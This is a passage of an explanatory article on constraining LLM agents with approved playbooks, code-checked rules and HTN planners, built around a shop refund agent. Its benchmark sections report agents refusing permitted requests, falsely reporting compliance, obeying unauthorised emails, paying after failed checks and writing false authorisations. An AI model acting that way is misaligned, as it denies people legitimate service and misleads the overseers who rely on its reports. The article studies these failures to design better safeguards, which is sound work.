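# Constraining language-model agents with approved playbooks and planning search

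## What it means to constrain an agent with a playbook and a planner

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), a program trained to produce text, running in a loop in which it reads the situation, calls a tool, sees the result and continues. Companies use such agents to answer customers, write software and fill in forms. An agent can handle the same task differently each time, and some of its tools spend money or change records, so the people who deploy it usually want to limit what it does. One way is to combine a playbook with a planner. The playbook is a set of procedures and rules for the agent that people approve in advance. The planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, choosing among the courses of action the playbook allows. Scripts guided human operators and machines long before language models existed, and automated planning dates from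 the early decades of AI research.

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, says an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model requests no tool. Because the model only produces text and ordinary code carries out the actions, a designer can attach limits where that code executes tool calls.

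Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, write the same loop as a probability. Given the history $h_t$ of everything up to step $t$, the model produces some reasoning $z_t$ and then an action $a_t$:

$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

A playbook enforced by code restricts the second factor. It removes some values of $a_t$ whatever the reasoning was.

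### Between a fixed workflow and a free agent

Systems differ in how many of the steps are fixed in code. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, places workflows at one end, where the model and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents at the other, where the model directs its own steps. In a workflow for shop returns, the programmer fixes the order of steps: look up the purchase, check who is asking, inspect the item, and issue the refund. The model may write the emails or examine a photograph of a torn sleeve, but it never chooses the next step. An agent gets the same tools and an instruction to resolve the customer's problem. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound over many turns, so developers commonly add a stopping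 condition such as a maximum number of iterations.

*Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this contrast, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both systems. In one, the model steered every step. In the other, a Python program controlled the steps, and the model wrote the program and repaired it after failures. On simulated telecom customer service, the program-run agent succeeded in all four attempts on 71.9% of tasks, against 47.4% for the model-run agent. On WorkArena L1, a set of office tasks on a business web platform, the model-run agent succeeded more often, 84.9% against 62.4%, at well under half the cost. The WorkArena result is weaker evidence because it rests on only 31 tasks (p = 0.041). No person approved the programs in either case, so the comparison bears on fixed control flow and provides little evidence about playbooks as such. The results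 fit the guide's advice fairly well, which is that code is steadier on tasks with a regular structure and poorly suited to others.

The combined design lies between these two. The playbook limits what the agent may do, and search chooses among the allowed actions by predicting where each one leads. A playbook alone can allow several actions at once without indicating which one helps, while a planner without a playbook will use any action that reaches the goal, including ones the shop would never have agreed to.

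### A refund agent and the vocabulary of planning

Suppose a shop lets an agent handle returns with six tools: find order, check identity, inspect return, refund, give store credit and ask manager. The playbook has two rules. The agent must check the customer's identity before any payment, and a manager must approve any refund above 100. Store credit counts as a payment, so the first rule covers it, but the second rule applies only to refunds.

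Cloud providers already sell tools for enforcing such rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the documentation for Amazon's agent platform, gives the example of a refund tool that only a user called John may use, and only for refunds of up to $500. (The written requirement allows a refund of exactly $500, but the code beneath it allows only amounts below 500, a mistake that a review before approval ought to catch.) AWS's *Temporal policies* covers rules that depend on earlier events. Its example permits a sale of shares only if someone approved that same sale within the previous hour, and the system refuses any request that no rule permits. The shop's two rules also make a payment depend on an earlier event.

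*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) defines planning as the search for a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into the goal state. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, for example that the order is on record, the price is 140, and nobody has confirmed the customer's identity. The *goal* is the set of facts that should hold at the end, for example that the customer has the 140 back. An *action* is one use of a tool. A *precondition* is what must be true before the agent can take an action, and an *effect* is what the action makes true. The whole model for the refund agent fits in a table.

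| Tool | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Find order | Customer has given an order number | Order and price on record |
| Check identity | Order on record | Identity confirmed |
| Inspect return | Order on record | Item's condition on record |
| Refund | Order on record; identity confirmed; if above 100, manager's approval | Money returned |
| Give store credit | Order on record; identity confirmed | Credit issued |
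| Ask manager | Order on record | Approval on record |

Some of these preconditions come from how the tools work. For example, the system must find an order before anyone can refund it. The identity and approval conditions come from the playbook. The planner treats both kinds the same way, so the rules that people approved limit its search.

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, give the standard formal version. Let $s$ be the state, written as a set of facts. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, facts it adds, $\mathrm{add}(a)$, and facts it deletes, $\mathrm{del}(a)$. The available actions and the predicted next state are then

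$$A(s) = \{a \mid \mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s\}, \qquad T(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

The function $T$ is a *world model*, meaning whatever the system uses to predict the result of an action without taking it. It can be a table, a simulator or a second language model. Once the order is on record, six tools give 216 possible sequences of three actions. Only two of them end with a permitted refund of 140. The agent must check identity and ask the manager, in either order, and then issue the refund. Larger playbooks also contain approved ways of breaking a task into smaller tasks, which hierarchical task networks organise for search.

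### The combined loop

Suppose a customer wants a refund of 140 for a jacket and the agent has just found the order. One pass through the combined loop goes as follows.

1. *Read the state.* The order is on record at 140. Nobody has confirmed the customer's identity, and no manager has approved anything.
2. *List the permitted options.* The program compares each tool's preconditions with those facts. The agent may check identity, inspect the return or ask the manager. Refund and store credit are off the list.
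3. *Predict their results.* The planner applies the world model to each option, then to the options that open up after it, and finds the two sequences that end in a refund.
4. *Choose.* Both take three steps. A customer who fails the identity check would have wasted the manager's time, so a planner that counts this cost puts the identity check first.
5. *Check.* A runtime check, which is code outside the language model, compares this one action with the rules before it runs. The step repeats some of the second, on purpose, because the planner may have been working from an outdated or mistaken copy of the state.
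6. *Act.* The tool runs.
7. *Observe.* The real result replaces the predicted one, and the loop starts again.

If the customer fails the identity check, no permitted sequence reaches the goal any more, so the agent should escalate by passing the decision to a person.

Albinhassan and colleagues tested the two central steps, the restricted list and the search, on simulated household chores. Their system first explores the rooms and records what it finds as a set of facts. A language model then writes a plan, but at each step it can only produce text that spells out an action whose preconditions hold. A plan made entirely of valid actions can still miss the goal, so the system compares plans using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and spends more effort on those that have scored well. The search scores plans by whether they reach the goal and, if they don't, by how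 far from it they end and how long they are. On ALFWorld, one of the two household benchmarks, restriction alone or search alone solved under a third of tasks, while the two together solved over 95%.

This result may not carry over to a shop, for two reasons. First, the preconditions in a household simulator describe what is physically possible, such as having to open a fridge before taking out the apple, and nobody had to approve them. Second, the guarantee that every plan can run holds only if the model of effects is right and the system has read the state correctly. Most of the remaining failures came from misreading the state, and the refund agent has the same weakness. If it records an identity as confirmed because the customer's email sounded convincing, it can follow the rules at every later step and still pay the wrong person.

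The playbook and the planner don't always depend on each other this strongly. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) started from a language model that chose its own actions and added only a check on preconditions. Task success rose by 40% on average, and the agent needed about ten fewer steps. How much search adds to such a check probably depends on how well the model already chooses actions and whether it can recover from a refused action by trying another.

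The last step of the loop matters because predictions are sometimes wrong. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues used a planner to direct LLM agents that booked flights, hotels and taxis. Sometimes an agent booked something other than what the plan specified, or bookings clashed in time, as when a taxi reached the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in. A monitoring module compared each result with the plan, updated the state and ran the planner again. Daneshi and colleagues present this as a demonstration and report no success rates. They explain that the difficulty will last because an LLM agent is free to choose how it carries out a step, so the planner cannot list every outcome in advance.

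### Three aims that come apart

People constrain agents to get more tasks done, to make behaviour predictable, or to prevent harm. A design can achieve one of these goals and fail at another, though discussions often conflate them.

Agents often break rules while completing a task. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) used 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, with software that checked each action for permission, evidence and prohibited conduct as the agent took it. Across 14 models, 921 runs reached every required outcome, and 254 of those broke at least one rule. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs but passed all the checks in only 52.5%. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found violations in 27–78% of three models' successful runs on simulated retail and airline service tasks, though its count relies on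 another language model as judge. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke a procedural rule. These figures measure compliance with procedure and only roughly indicate harm, since a violation such as a skipped confirmation may still leave the final records correct.

*BABA-Bench* also gives some idea of what search could add. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified safe route through each case, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Completion and compliance both rose. But the program that found those routes had access to the whole case, including facts that an agent has to find out by asking. A planner in a real office would start with less information, so these figures are better read as an upper limit.

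Predictable behaviour need not be harmless either. In one case, about a mobility scooter, 16 runs reached all the required outcomes, and all 16 put the same false patient authorisation on a consent form. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from correctness. They run each task several times and score it $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 15 models and 24 months of releases, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They also keep safety out of the combined score, because an average would hide a rare disaster.

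The refund agent can go wrong in each of these ways. If it sends every case to the manager, it is predictable and does little damage but finishes almost nothing by itself. If the shop sets the goal as "complaint closed" instead of "money returned", the planner can settle the case of the 140 jacket with store credit right after the identity check, without involving the manager. That completes more cases and breaks neither rule, but the shop may or may not be happy with it. In the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common violation was a wrong amount in a charge or refund. Neither of the shop's two rules would stop the agent from refunding 90 on an item that cost 60. To prevent that, the shop would need a third rule that ties the refund to the price on record.

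## How a playbook is written down, and how well models follow one given as text

The refund agent's rules are so far a few English sentences, which the shop could paste into the agent's prompt. It could also write them as a numbered list of steps, a flow chart, a set of approved task breakdowns, or rules that a program checks. The format determines how much the shop relies on the language model. A refund can go wrong whenever the model overlooks or misreads a rule that is only in the prompt, but a program that checks each payment blocks any refund that breaks a rule as written, whatever text the model produces.

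### Five forms, from least to most binding

In Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building customer-service agents, a "playbook" is a feature that consists mostly of prose. According to Google Cloud's *Playbooks* documentation, the developer writes a name, a goal, instructions and some sample conversations, and defines parameters, which store facts such as an order number. On every turn, the platform assembles a prompt containing the goal and instructions word for word, the tools available to that playbook, as many samples as fit, and the conversation so far. Leaving a refund tool off the list is a fairly firm limit, but an instruction to check the customer's identity before using the tool is only text in the prompt, and the model might not follow it.

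Context can be lost when one playbook passes a customer to another, because the second receives only a summary of the earlier conversation. Google Cloud also warns that a long chain of calls between "task playbooks" can lose context, because the model has to regenerate the parameter values at each call. A shop that put the identity check in one task playbook and the payment in another would rely on the model to pass on the result of the check correctly. The newer "routine playbooks" keep parameters in session storage, which the documentation describes as more reliable.

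Agent Skills files are another kind of prose playbook, containing procedures that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Companies can also give an agent the standard operating procedures (SOPs) they wrote for their own staff. According to *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), the prevailing pattern is for a developer to place a policy or skills document in the context and trust it to govern everything the agent does afterwards.

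A step list gives the model less to work out. *Structural Planning for LLM Agents* describes the Routine format, in which each step has a number, a name and a detailed description, and may also name the tool to call and its inputs and outputs. On seven workflows from a company's human-resources department, adding a Routine raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's tool calls from 41.1% to 96.3%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-14B from 32.6% to 83.3%. When the researchers removed the tool names from the steps, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell to 71.9%. These tests compared models with and without the written steps, so they don't show how well the models would have done with the same procedure in ordinary prose. The model is also still responsible for following the steps, unless a program gives them to it one at a time.

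With a flow graph, a program does exactly that. It stores the steps as nodes, joins them with arrows for the permitted moves, and keeps track of where the conversation is. The model might draft the email at one node and judge at another whether the customer has agreed to store credit, but the program makes the move. Dialogflow CX lets a playbook hand a conversation over to such a flow, and *SOPRAG* (2026) lists research systems that turn written procedures into workflows. The order of the steps is then certain. Whether the model judged the customer's answer correctly is not. (A script can also fix some steps and leave others open as choice points.)

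Task-network methods let a playbook include alternative ways to do a task. Each method is an approved way of breaking a task into smaller tasks, together with the conditions under which it applies. The shop could approve one method for refunds above 100 (check identity, ask manager, refund) and a shorter one for smaller amounts. A planner picks among the methods and breaks tasks down until only tool calls remain, so every plan it returns is built from approved breakdowns.

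Machine-checked rules list conditions instead of laying out a path, and code tests each tool call against those conditions at runtime. The model may also receive the rules as prose, or it may encounter them only when the code rejects a call.

| Form | What the model sees | Who enforces it | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose in the prompt | The full text, or a summary after a handover | The model | Nothing |
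| Step list | Numbered steps, often with tool names | The model, unless a program feeds it the steps | Nothing, or the order of steps |
| Flow graph | Usually the current step | The program that moves between nodes | The order of steps |
| Task-network methods | The open task, or a single step | The planner | Every plan consists of approved breakdowns |
| Machine-checked rules | Refusals, and perhaps the rules as prose | Code at the tool call | No call runs that breaks a rule as written |

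The guarantees in the lower rows hold only if the system has recorded the facts correctly. Designers can combine the forms. For example, a shop might well want a prose playbook for tone and judgement, with a few checked rules for payments.

### The refund rules in prose and in code

With the third rule that ties a refund to the price on record, the shop's playbook might read like this in a prompt:

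> Before you pay a customer anything, by refund or by store credit, check the customer's identity. A refund above 100 also needs a manager's approval. Never refund more than the price on the order.

The same rules in a simple made-up notation for a program to check:

```
allow refund(order, amount) only if
    identity_confirmed(order.customer)
    and (amount <= 100 or manager_approved(order, amount))
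    and amount <= order.price

allow store_credit(order, amount) only if
    identity_confirmed(order.customer)
```

Writing the playbook as code forces the shop to settle questions that the prose version leaves open. In the prose, "the customer" could mean whoever is writing to the shop, while the code requires a check on the person named in the order. The code also ties the manager's approval to one order and one amount, so approval for 120 doesn't cover 140, and the shop has to decide whether it wants that rule. But the code contains no advice about what to do after a refusal, which a sentence of prose can easily supply.

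Real procedures need only a few ways of combining conditions. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses four: a single condition, a list where all must hold, a list where one is enough, and a chain that the agent must verify in a set order. These can nest, as in the refund rule, where "amount at most 100 or manager's approval" is one item in a list of conditions that must all hold.

The harder part is translating a company's prose into conditions like these. *MANTRA*, a system that generates compliance tests from informal instructions, uses a logic solver to find and repair inconsistencies before it accepts a test. *MANTRA* (2026) justifies this extra work on the grounds that language-model judges, though easier to set up, are unreliable on ordering rules, preconditions and forbidden actions over long records of an agent's actions.

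### Short policies and long ones

The best-known test of how well agents follow a prose playbook is τ-bench (tau-bench), which Sierra launched in June 2024. The agent gets tools, a database and a written policy for an airline or a shop. A second language model plays the customer and follows a hidden instruction, such as to change a booking. A later version, τ²-bench, added telecom support, where the agent has to talk the customer through steps that only the customer can take, such as changing a setting on a phone. Some tasks test whether the agent carries out a permitted change correctly, and others whether it refuses a forbidden one. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), a run succeeds only if the final database is correct and certain statements about the conversation are true.

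In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark into Japanese and published recent scores. They found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, for instance, the customer's instruction didn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so matching the reference answer was luck. The original scoring also discarded runs in which a model kept returning empty or malformed output, instead of counting them as failures. Discarding them raised the small model Qwen3.5-4B's score on the airline tasks from 28.7% to 93.3%. The table gives success rates in per cent with the scoring corrected. The invalid tasks were repaired only in the Japanese version.

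| Model | Language | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Japanese | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Japanese | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | English | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Japanese | 89.3 | 81.6 | 98.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | English | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | English | 28.7 | 50.9 | 52.0 |

Strong models probably follow a playbook given as text better than the table suggests. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 95.1% of its English runs and GLM-5.2 in 94.3%. In retail, Yano and colleagues used a language model to identify the cause of each of GLM-5.2's 63 failed Japanese runs. It attributed 23 failures to the agent and 36 to the simulated customer straying from its instructions.

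So a good current model mostly obeys a short policy for a familiar kind of business. Panavas and colleagues point out that τ-bench policies are only a few pages long and that all tasks in a domain share one policy, so a model could learn the rules from repeated exposure without reading the policy closely. Two newer benchmarks use policies that are harder to read.

The first, Sierra's own *𝜏³-Bench*, adds a banking domain with 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The agent has to find the right procedure, and can discover some tools only by reading the documents. To handle a disputed payment, it may have to freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. At launch the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of tasks. It succeeded on only 40% when testers gave it exactly the documents it needed, so finding the rule was only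 part of the difficulty. Scores have since roughly doubled. On the *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.8 Max led in December 2026 with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

HANDBOOK.md, by Panavas and colleagues, has 65 tasks. Each puts the agent in a fictional company with files, email, chat, a calendar and an expert-written handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The request is short and ordinary, such as dealing with today's unread emails according to the handbook. No two tasks share the same set of rules, because the task builders changed the thresholds and the names of approvers. Code checks the final state of every file and service against 824 criteria, 28% of which test that the agent did *not* do something. In one task, a university employee wants exit interviews scheduled for departing staff. The calendar starts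 with 283 events and must end with exactly 286, and the agent also has to notice that the handbook's author has amended the procedure by email.

The best of thirty model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 36.2% of runs. Most of the other leading models stayed below 25%. When Panavas and colleagues forgave one failed criterion per run, the leaders' scores roughly doubled, so a typical failed run nearly finished the job but broke one rule or missed one item. The failed runs had similar mistakes. Agents obeyed an email from someone who had no authority to ask, lost details of a rule along the way, or reported compliance that they hadn't achieved. They also carried out a required check and then acted against its result, as an agent in the shop would if it ran the identity check, saw it fail and paid anyway.

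Microsoft built ThinkingBox-Bench, a benchmark of 507 tasks, specifically around false reports by agents. In its example, an AI travel agent tells a guest that it has added a request for a quiet room, but the field in the booking is still empty. A grader who read only the conversation might pass the agent.

Code at the tool call would stop the payment after a failed identity check, but it could do little about a false report. Panavas and colleagues think that for documents of this length, companies can currently deploy only one option, which is to rely on the model to check its own compliance. That may be too pessimistic for a company that cares mainly about a few rules, since it could enforce those in code and leave the rest of the handbook as prose.

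### Too much obedience, and too many tools

A model can also fail by refusing what the rules permit. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) can detect this because each task is labelled with whether the procedure allows the customer's request. The version released in June 2025 has 167 tools, seven service domains and over 900 test cases. The agent reads the rules as prose, while a parallel program applies the same rules as code. To pass, an agent must break no constraint, leave the database as the program would have left it, and carry out the required checks before the main action. The last requirement catches agents that guess right without checking. Among the 18 models tested, reasoning models such as o4-mini did best, and many other strong models passed only 30–50% of cases. Customers could also persuade agents to ignore the rules fairly easily.

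*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) used the same benchmark to separate the two kinds of error. With the rules in the prompt, the agent scored 94% on safety, but its success fell to 64% because it turned down requests that the procedure allowed. Adding a second language model to vet each action raised safety to 98% but cut success to 24%. As the number of rules rose from 1 to 17, the prompted agent's success on permitted tasks dropped from 87% to 18%. A shop that adds a rule to its prompt after each incident might therefore see fewer bad refunds and conclude that the playbook is working, while the agent turns away more customers with valid claims.

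Amazon's *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark with nearly the same name, tests whether agents can carry out industrial procedures. Its 2,411 tasks are based on procedures collected from experts in 12 business domains, and they come with simulated tools and known correct outputs. The 11 models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are somewhat old. The best average was 72.4%, for Claude 4 Opus running in a ReAct loop, where the model writes out its reasoning before each tool call. Newer models didn't always do better. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, reached 63.3% in the same loop. The best result on each procedure ranged from 100% for registering patients to 58% for verifying business customers.

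The tool list mattered as much as the text. On a video-annotation procedure that needs six tools, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded on 37% of tasks when it had only those six, and on 20.8% when the list also included 20 plausible but useless tools. This is a reason, apart from safety, to restrict the tool list for each procedure.

It is less clear which features of a written procedure make it hard to follow. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues) sorts tasks from 23 business procedures into those with many options and those with deep branching. In Amazon's data, branching does not look like the main obstacle. The average success rate was 84% on a procedure with 12 decision points, but 28% on the much longer video-annotation procedure, which has only two. Document length may explain the difference, but Nandi and colleagues acknowledge that the two procedures also differ in their tools and subject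 matter.

### Repeated runs and long runs

An average success rate does not show whether an agent that handled a case correctly today will do so tomorrow. τ-bench therefore has a second measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all of $k$ separate attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

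Testers estimate the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ runs of a task by running the task $n$ times and counting the successes $c$. The estimate is the share of possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With three successes in four runs and $k=2$, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is one half.

Pass@k is the chance that *at least one* of $k$ attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) reports both on τ²-bench for $k$ from 1 to 4. The two can differ widely: an agent with an 80% chance of success on each task has a pass@4 of 99.8% and a pass^4 of 41%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test four answers and keep the one that works, but not a shop issuing refunds, because a wrong refund has already been sent.

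Pass^4 also depends on how failures are spread over tasks. An agent that always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth averages 80% on single runs, and its pass^4 is also 80%. Its owner could find the tasks it always fails and send them to a person. Qi and colleagues' telecom result, where the program-run agent beat the model-run one, is a pass^4 figure, and it shows a gain in consistency that single-run averages could have understated.

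Small error rates also build up within one run. Suppose an agent complies with the playbook at each step with probability 0.98, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of a run of 20 steps without a violation is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

so about one run in three breaks a rule somewhere. For 99% of such runs to be clean, compliance at each step would have to be about 99.95%.

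Errors are seldom independent, though. If no run has more than one error, the share of clean runs falls to 60%. If the errors all occur in the same runs, the share can be as high as 98%, with the other 2% of runs going wrong at every step. An agent that misreads a rule at the start tends towards this second pattern. Fewer of the shop's customers are then affected, but the agent will probably make the same mistake the next time the case comes up.

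The HANDBOOK.md scores are close to what we would expect if an agent met each criterion independently. Tasks have 12.7 criteria on average, so a success rate of about 92% per criterion would produce the best model's 36% of perfect runs. If one failure is forgiven, the predicted share of successful runs rises to about 74%, which agrees with the rough doubling that Panavas and colleagues saw. This is only a rough check, since tasks differ in difficulty and number of criteria, but it suggests that an agent can get most individual rules right and still have a low strict score.

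### Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

A plan the model writes for itself is also just text in its context, and agents may depart from it in much the same way. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The model first declares one of four planning modes. A *predefined* plan is complete before the agent starts and never changes. In *sequential* mode, the agent takes one step at a time and revises the rest of the plan. In *hierarchical* mode, one part of the system splits the task into sub-goals and gives them to other parts. In *search* mode, the system writes several plans, carries out each one, and has a judging model pick the best result.

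The study compares three conditions. In the first, the agent works in a plain ReAct loop without declaring anything. In the second, it declares a mode and writes a plan, which goes into the prompt of the same loop. In the third, a program reads the declaration and starts an executor built for that mode, so the plan determines which step comes next. The tasks come from ALFWorld (household chores), SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and two web-browsing benchmarks, WebArena and Mind2Web.

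When the plan was only text, agents often abandoned it. A rule-based checker counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out all its steps in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between. Agents kept 22–27% of plans on ALFWorld, 28–45% on Mind2Web, 12–25% on SWE-bench and 42–68% on WebArena, depending on the model. (The abstract's range of 22–45% leaves out WebArena and Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench.) On ALFWorld, agents kept longer plans less often: 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with more. For Qwen and Gemma, the drop is steeper than a constant error rate per step would produce, perhaps because longer plans tend to be for harder tasks.

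These percentages are rough. On 100 sampled runs, the checker's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. Apparently even a careful reader often can't tell whether an agent has followed a plan written in ordinary language. Anyone auditing an agent against a prose playbook would have the same difficulty.

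Enforcing the declared mode raised success in many cases, but not in all. These are the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in per cent:

| Arrangement | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| Declared plan as text only | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 |
| Predefined mode, enforced | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Sequential mode, enforced | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
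| Hierarchical mode, enforced | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Search mode, enforced | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 |
| Mode the model chose, enforced | 72.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 |

In Oota and colleagues' table, the big improvements came with the hierarchical and search modes. Holding the agent strictly to a fixed plan helped a little on ALFWorld, made almost no difference on SWE-bench, and lowered the score by ten points on WebArena, where some departures from the plan were presumably sensible reactions to what the website showed. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that the largest gains come from executing plans properly. Search gets several attempts, but this doesn't fully explain its advantage. When the researchers gave the plain loop three attempts and the same judge, search still scored 12 to 38 points higher on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 points higher on WebArena.

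The models' choices of mode did no better than the same choices randomly reshuffled among the tasks, and using the single best mode for every task usually beat letting the model decide. On ALFWorld, a language model's quality scores for the plans had almost no relation to whether the task succeeded (correlations of at most 0.18). The study didn't test human reviewers, but if they are no better at judging plans, approving a playbook after only reading it would be a weak safeguard, and a shop would be wise to run it on test cases first.

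The search result is also difficult to transfer to a shop. The search executor runs each candidate plan in full and keeps the best outcome. That works in a simulated kitchen, which resets between attempts, but the money for a refund has already left the account by the time a judge can compare that outcome with the alternatives. A planner for the refund agent has to rely on its world model instead.

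## Searching a library of approved methods

A planner with a world model can test a course of action and discard it before any money moves. The shop also needs the planner to test only courses of action that people have approved. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning ensures this by building every plan from a library of approved methods. *SHOP* (Nau, Cao and colleagues, 1999) introduced one such planner, the Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner, whose search procedure is short enough to follow in full.

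### How the search runs

SHOP keeps a list of tasks still to do and a prediction of the state at the current point in the plan. It always works on the first task in the list. If that task is an action, SHOP adds it to the plan and applies its effects to the predicted state. If it is a larger task, SHOP looks for methods whose conditions hold in the predicted state, picks one, and puts its smaller tasks at the front of the list. When SHOP can't continue, it *backtracks*, returning to the last place where it had another method to try and restoring the state it had predicted there.

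```
plan(state, tasks):
    if tasks is empty: return an empty plan
    first, rest = the first task, the remaining tasks

    if first is an action:
        if its preconditions do not hold in state: return FAIL
        later = plan(state after first, rest)
        if later is FAIL: return FAIL
        return first, followed by later

    for each method of first whose conditions hold in state:
        result = plan(state, smaller tasks of the method + rest)
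        if result is not FAIL: return result
    return FAIL
```

The loop near the end does the backtracking. SHOP plans steps in the order the agent will carry them out, so it has a complete predicted state whenever it tests a condition. This lets it handle conditions that most planners of the time could not, including arithmetic and calls to outside programs (Nau, Cao and colleagues, 2000, *SHOP and M-SHOP*). In the shop example, a condition could compare a price with a limit or look up the duty roster.

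### A method library for refunds

Five methods for three tasks are enough for a small library:

| Task | Method | Conditions | Smaller tasks, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle return | Standard return | None | Find order; check identity; inspect return; settle |
| Settle | Money back | Customer wants the money back | Get approval; refund |
| Settle | Store credit | Customer accepts credit | Give store credit |
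| Get approval | Small amount | Price is 100 or less | None |
| Get approval | Manager | Price is above 100; a manager is on duty | Ask manager |

With six tools, there are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ sequences of five actions. The library permits three sequences of any length:

- find order, check identity, inspect return, refund (for prices up to 100)
- find order, check identity, inspect return, ask manager, refund (for higher prices)
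- find order, check identity, inspect return, give store credit

The rules alone are much looser than the methods. For the jacket at 140, 21 of the 7,776 sequences satisfy every precondition and end with the agent's only refund. Twelve of them repeat a step for no reason, and six are the same sensible procedure with the identity check, inspection and approval in different orders. The other three give the customer both store credit and a refund. The shop's rules don't forbid this double payment, but no method includes it, so the planner never generates it.

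The search backtracks if the same jacket is returned at a weekend, when no manager is on duty, by a customer who wants a refund but would accept credit. SHOP assumes that the starting state contains every relevant fact, so the price and the roster are already there.

1. The list contains only *handle return*. Its one method replaces it with find order, check identity, inspect return and settle.
2. The planner applies the predicted effects of the three actions. No tool has run yet.
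3. *Settle* is now first in the list, and both its methods are usable, which makes it a choice point. The planner tries money back, so the list becomes get approval, refund.
4. *Get approval* has no usable method, because the price is above 100 and there is nobody to ask. This branch fails.
5. The planner goes back to *settle* and tries store credit. That action's preconditions hold, the list is then empty, and the search returns a plan.

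The order of the methods is also a policy, so whoever approves a library has to approve the order as well. If the shop listed store credit first, everyone willing to accept credit would get it, even for an item costing 60. Order has a similar effect in a travel example by Nau and colleagues. A traveller with $80 wants to go eight miles uptown, and the only plan SHOP finds is a taxi for $9.50, although a bus makes the same trip for $1. This happens because their library allows the bus only when the conditions for a taxi fail.

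### What approving the methods guarantees

A plan $P = (p_1,\dots,p_n)$ *achieves* the tasks $(t_1,\dots,t_k)$ from a state $S$, in the definition that Nau and colleagues give, in any of three cases:

- The plan and the task list are both empty.
- $t_1$ is an action, $p_1$ carries it out, and $(p_2,\dots,p_n)$ achieves $(t_2,\dots,t_k)$ from the state after $p_1$.
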